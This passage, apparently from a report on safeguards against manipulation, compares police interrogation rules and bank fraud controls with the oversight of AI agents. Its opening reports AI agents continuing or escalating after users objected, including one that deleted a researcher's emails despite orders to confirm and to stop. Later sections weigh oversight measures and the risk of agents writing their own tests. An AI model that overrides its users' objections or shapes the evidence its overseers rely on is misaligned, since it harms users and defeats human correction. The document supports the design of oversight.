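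Pausing doesn't always work either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collected incidents in which agents had caused trouble, some of which happened too fast for anyone to react. Among incidents with less autonomous systems, it counted 42 in which an attempt to intervene failed. In 25 of these, the agent carried on or went further after the user objected. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Collections of incidents leave out the times an agent stopped when asked, so they can't be used to estimate how often pausing fails.

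People who supervise AI systems can undo many of their mistakes. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million agent actions and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A bank transfer to a fraudster or a confession to murder is usually much harder to reverse than most agent actions. But 0.8% is still nearly 8,000 actions, and an overseer who is used to reversible actions may not notice an irreversible one.

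The biggest difference is that an AI system may not be trying to manipulate anyone. A con artist studies his victim and changes his story when she hesitates. Most of the bad approvals and missed faults described here came from ordinary inattention, or from errors that researchers had planted. This is partly reassuring, because a mistake with no manipulator behind it doesn't get more convincing when an overseer asks questions. But the actions in Yan's experiment and the suggestions to the radiologists were fixed in advance, so we can't tell from either study how overseers would cope with a system that adapted to their doubts.

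## Which safeguards work without relying on one person's resistance?

Some safeguards still work after a manipulator has won someone over. A bank that holds every unusually large payment for a day will delay a victim's payment no matter how firmly she believes in the investment. Other safeguards protect only the people who choose to use them. American suspects have a right to a lawyer, for example, but most waive their rights and agree to talk. Kassin and colleagues therefore recommend that young and vulnerable suspects have a lawyer in the room whether or not they ask for one.

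### Recording, rest and independent company

In England, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 took away much of the interrogator's control over a suspect's time and company. Police must record interviews, and they can usually hold a suspect for only 24 hours without charge. In serious cases a senior officer can extend this to 36 hours, but only a magistrates' court can extend it further. Suspects must normally get eight hours of continuous rest in any 24 under the Act's code of practice. Suspects under 18 and vulnerable adults must also have an "appropriate adult" with them, someone independent of the police who looks after their rights and welfare.

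The best evidence about the effects of recording interrogations comes from field trials with American police, which Kassin and colleagues describe. In one trial, 61 investigators inspected a staged crime scene and then interrogated a man playing the suspect. Hidden cameras filmed every session, but the researchers told only half of the investigators about them. Those who knew used minimization less often, and the mock suspects thought these investigators tried less hard to get a confession.

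Recording also gives outsiders better evidence. In a second trial, experienced officers interrogated innocent people about a mock crime. Their written reports often left out the tactics they had used. People who read an officer's report were more likely to think the suspect was guilty than people who read a transcript of the same session.

Some police worried that suspects would refuse to talk on camera. In a third trial, researchers randomly chose which of 122 real suspects to tell that a camera was running. None of those who were told refused to continue, and they confessed about as often as those who weren't.

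A recording doesn't protect anyone unless somebody watches it critically and can act on it. Judges and juries have sometimes trusted false confessions even when they could see how police obtained them. Viewers who see only the suspect tend to underestimate the pressure on him, so Kassin and colleagues recommend filming the suspect and the interrogator equally.

They also suggest that police departments limit the total time, including breaks, that detectives can hold and question a suspect, and require a supervisor's permission to exceed it. The evidence for a limit comes mainly from sleep experiments and case files, not trials of the limits themselves. A supervisor who wants the case solved is also a weaker check than a magistrate.

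A companion needs to know what to do as well as be independent. Parents often fail to protect their children during questioning because they don't understand the situation any better than the children do.

### Keeping false evidence out

England, Germany, Japan and several other countries ban police from lying to suspects about evidence. American police may still lie to adults in most circumstances, but since 2021 ten states have passed laws against lying to minors. Nobody knows how many innocent suspects confess, so it is hard to measure how many false confessions these bans prevent. The bans also can't stop detectives from presenting false evidence they believe is true, which Kassin and colleagues point out has the same effect on a suspect as a lie.

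A ban works better if police have another way to question people. In the PEACE model, which Britain, Norway, Australia and New Zealand use, interviewers build rapport, explain the process and ask for a full account. They can hold back some of their evidence and later ask the suspect to explain any contradictions. The aim is to get information that police can check rather than a confession.

Catlin and colleagues pooled laboratory experiments and found that the odds of a false confession were 4.4 times as high with accusatory questioning as with information-gathering interviews, although the interval is wide (about 1.8 to 11). If 10 of 100 innocent people confessed in an information-gathering interview, about 33 would confess under accusatory questioning. Guilty people seemed to confess less often under accusatory questioning, but this difference could be due to chance. So there is no sign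 that police would lose true confessions by switching to information-gathering interviews, though only five experiments made that comparison directly and most participants were students.

Another safeguard is to withhold news of a confession from people whose evidence could contradict it. A confession can sway even fingerprint experts, so Kassin and colleagues recommend that police not tell forensic examiners, pathologists or witnesses that a suspect has confessed.

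Even an independent check is useless if nobody has to act on it. In *Interrogation and Confessions*, Leo describes the case of Danial Williams, the sailor who confessed to a murder in Norfolk, Virginia, after police questioned him overnight. DNA tests excluded him and three other men who confessed to the same crime under interrogation, but courts convicted all four. The DNA belonged to a fifth man, who said he had acted alone. Leo recommends pretrial hearings at which a judge would assess whether a confession is reliable and could keep it from the jury.

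### Slowing payments and involving someone else

A bank is much more likely to save a customer's money before it leaves the account than after. In Britain, banks recovered only 16% of the money in reimbursable scam claims after a new reimbursement rule took effect, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

Since October 2025, Singapore's major banks have held or rejected digital transfers that would, within 24 hours, take more than half the money out of an account containing at least S$50,000. A hold lasts 24 hours, during which the customer can cancel the payment. The banks chose the S$50,000 threshold partly because a lower one could cause too many false alerts, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025).

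The hold also inconveniences honest customers. Fintech News Singapore reports that it applies even when people move money to their own account at another bank, because the banks can't verify who owns that account. According to OCBC's *Safety and Security*, customers can't opt out. This restricts their freedom, but an optional hold would be weaker because a fraudster could ask the victim to switch it off.

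A day's delay should help most against a caller who needs the money in the next ten minutes. It may do little for someone who has trusted a fraudster for months and will still believe him the next morning. That person also needs to hear from someone the fraudster doesn't control.

Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, studied American state laws that let brokers and investment advisers delay a suspicious payment from an older client's account, often for 15 to 25 days, and contact a person the client has named, such as a relative. Privacy laws had previously made that contact difficult. States adopted the laws at different times, so the researchers could compare places that already had one with places that did not.

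Reports of financial abuse fell by 3% of a standard deviation in the first year and 7% in the second. In another version of the paper, Carlin and colleagues put the drop at 0.3 cases a month per county by the second year and 0.6 by the fourth. These effects are small, but FBI crime data also showed a fall, so the drop probably wasn't just due to advisers reporting less. The effect was stronger where older people were more isolated. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that contacting the trusted person resolved nine in ten cases, with a hold as the last resort. Complaints against advisers did not increase, according to Rice Business.

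A trusted contact is sometimes the abuser. Family members were suspects in 36% of the cases in one American sample, so it makes sense that the laws don't require advisers to call the contact.

Bank staff can also step in, though the evidence for training them is less certain. Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* describes a six-month pilot at 82 American banks and credit unions. Employees who took an online course saved customers an average of $865 each, compared with $70 for untrained employees, according to AARP, an advocacy group for older people that created the course and helped run the study. Trained employees reported exploitation four times as often, so some of the difference may come from better record-keeping. A few large rescues could also raise the average a lot.

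Staff at British bank branches can call the police immediately under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. FF News' *Banking Protocol Prevents £25m in Fraud and Leads to 197 Arrests* reports that 3,682 early calls each prevented an average of £6,720 in fraud. The figures leave out customers who talked staff into letting a payment through, so they don't measure how often the scheme fails.

### Making banks pay, and letting police step in

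Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who were tricked into sending a domestic payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both lose money if they let a fraudulent payment through. Frontier Economics found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. The extra delays and questions fell mainly on riskier payments, and Frontier found little evidence of wider harm to customers.

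The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. Fraud fell most at the banks where it had been highest, which could be because the rule worked or because unusually high figures often fall anyway. The estimate covers only scams that victims reported within six months, so it is weak evidence about long investment frauds. Losses on international payments, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Banks also adopted several controls together, so the evaluation can't isolate the effect of payment delays.

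UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, argues that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud". It reports that scam claims rose in 2025, but it counts claims when banks close them, so some of these scams happened before the reimbursement rule took effect. Banks also have an interest in sharing the cost with other industries.

Singapore has gone further by letting police restrict a likely victim's own accounts. Under the Protection from Scams Act 2025, an order blocks the person's transfers, cash machine use and credit for up to 30 days, and police can extend it five times. The person can still get money for living expenses. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that the government promised to use the orders only as a last resort.

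A restriction order can protect someone's savings without changing their mind. Police had issued 12 by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They lifted one because the person no longer seemed to be at risk. Two ran to the legal maximum, which suggests that after about six months police still thought those people might pay the scammers.

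The loss of autonomy is serious, since the police are overruling an adult about her own money. Ten of the 12 people had to ask the police for money for daily expenses, and the police approved these requests. The government decided not to prioritise gentler restrictions, such as transaction limits, because banks said these would require significant changes to their systems.

It is too early to say how much the orders help. Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). But police recorded 16,821 scam cases in those six months, so a dozen orders can't explain much of the fall.

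A phone call can protect businesses from a common fraud in which someone poses as a supplier or executive, often from a hacked email account, and asks for payment to a new bank account. Losses from this fraud in Singapore nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, to S$57.3 million. J.P. Morgan's *JPM Call Back Guidelines* tell staff to make the call themselves, to use a number already on file and never one from the email or invoice, and to speak to the person responsible for the change. Otherwise the fraudster could confirm his own request. The reasoning is strong, but the guidelines are advice and don't measure how well the calls work.

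### Reviewers who don't answer to the requester

A call-back would not have saved Heartland Tri-State Bank, because its chief executive really had asked for the transfers. Dual control didn't save it either, because everyone who approved them worked for him.

Suppose there is a probability *d* that everyone asked to approve a bad transfer simply defers to the boss. Otherwise, each approver judges the transfer independently and wrongly approves it with probability *a*. With *n* approvers, the chance that the transfer goes through is

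*d* + (1 − *d*)*a*^*n*.

If each approver independently misses 30% of bad transfers (*a* = 30%) and nobody defers to the boss, two approvers let through 9%. If there is a 50% chance that both defer, they let through about 55%. Adding a third subordinate reduces this only to 51%, and no number of subordinates can bring it below 50%. But adding an outside reviewer who also misses 30% and doesn't defer to the boss would reduce it from 55% to about 16%.

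Outside review takes time, so it makes sense to save it for decisions where a mistake would be serious. One employee might approve a routine payment and two might approve a larger one, while the largest would need approval from someone whose job doesn't depend on the requester. The limits should cover running totals as well as single payments, as Singapore's 24-hour rule does. Otherwise several modest payments could do the same damage as a large one without reaching the outside reviewer.

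Employees also need to be able to refuse without suffering for it. Eftsure's *When instinct isn't enough* surveyed 1,015 Australians, and only 25% said they would feel comfortable questioning a suspicious payment request from a senior executive. Eftsure sells payment-security services, so the figure deserves some caution, but it fits what happened at Heartland.

Telling people they may refuse is probably not enough, since it stopped few participants in the Polish version of Milgram's experiment. Removing the need for a confrontation may work better. If a payment system can't release money until an outside reviewer signs, the employee doesn't have to tell her boss no.

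### Applying these safeguards to AI

The table marks a safeguard as tested with AI only if researchers have measured its effect, or something close to it, on people supervising an AI system.

| Safeguard | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the system doesn't control | A reviewer inspects the changed files and runs separate tests | Tested only elsewhere |
| A separate decision-maker | The person who talks to the system doesn't approve its release | Tested only elsewhere, and indirectly |
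| Fewer and more meaningful approvals | The agent asks before permanent deletions but not before routine edits | Tested with AI, with mixed results |
| Rotation | Overseers change shifts or swap systems | Untested as a defence against manipulation |
| Time to consult | An overseer can pause a decision and ask a colleague | Tested only elsewhere |

Independent evidence probably matters most, because several other safeguards depend on it. An overseer can take a week to decide and still be wrong if she has only the agent's own summary. A passed test also offers little reassurance if the agent wrote it or if it covers only basic functions. The best reason to expect independent evidence to help is that false evidence did harm in interrogation experiments, though those experiments did not test AI reviewers.

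A separate decision-maker can rely on the record without taking part in the conversation, so the system can't build a relationship with her or adjust its story when she hesitates. She should see the full log, not just a colleague's summary, since police reports of interrogations left out much of the pressure. But she can't follow up an odd answer herself, so she may need to send questions through the person who can. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mainly from the fingerprint experts whose judgments changed when they learned too much about a case.

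The evidence is mixed on whether asking for approval less often helps. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which suggests that shorter runs of prompts would help. But in Yan's experiment, people who had chosen when their assistant should ask still approved most of the out-of-scope actions it asked about. People may still answer carelessly when asked less often, so each request should state what will change and whether anyone can undo it.

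Rotating gatekeepers could limit fatigue and attachment, but it also gives a persistent system new people to persuade, some of whom may give in more easily than the first. Rotation is therefore safe only if each shift tells the next which requests it refused and why.

Time to consult is better supported by evidence from outside AI, including the nurses who could talk to colleagues before giving an overdose and the laws on trusted contacts. Other things also changed in both cases, so neither isolates the benefit of consulting someone. An overseer also needs permission to miss a deadline, or she won't have time to use her right to pause.

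### When extra checks make things worse

A common objection is that each new check encourages people to rely on the others, which can undo the benefit entirely. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80% of bad requests. A second reviewer joins, and both relax because each expects the other to catch mistakes. If each now catches 50% independently, together they catch only 75%. Adding the second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than about 55%.

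Too many checks tire reviewers, and an added signature may become a formality. Most of the requests that checks delay are honest, as bank customers in Singapore have found.

These are good reasons to choose checks carefully, but not to go back to relying on one person. Reviewers are less likely to rely on each other if they have different jobs. One might call a known number to confirm who made the request, while the other checks whether the action matches what the organisation agreed to. Each can then be responsible for a particular fact instead of vaguely sharing responsibility for the whole decision. Most routine requests need only one reviewer, which leaves more time for the dangerous ones.

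An organisation can test a check by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a bad request, as Anthropic did with its testers. It should tell staff beforehand that it does this and not punish those who miss one, since some phishing tests have caused resentment. If reviewers approve nearly all of the imitations, adding another signature is unlikely to help. It would be better to change what the reviewers see, how many requests they handle or whom they answer to, and then test again.
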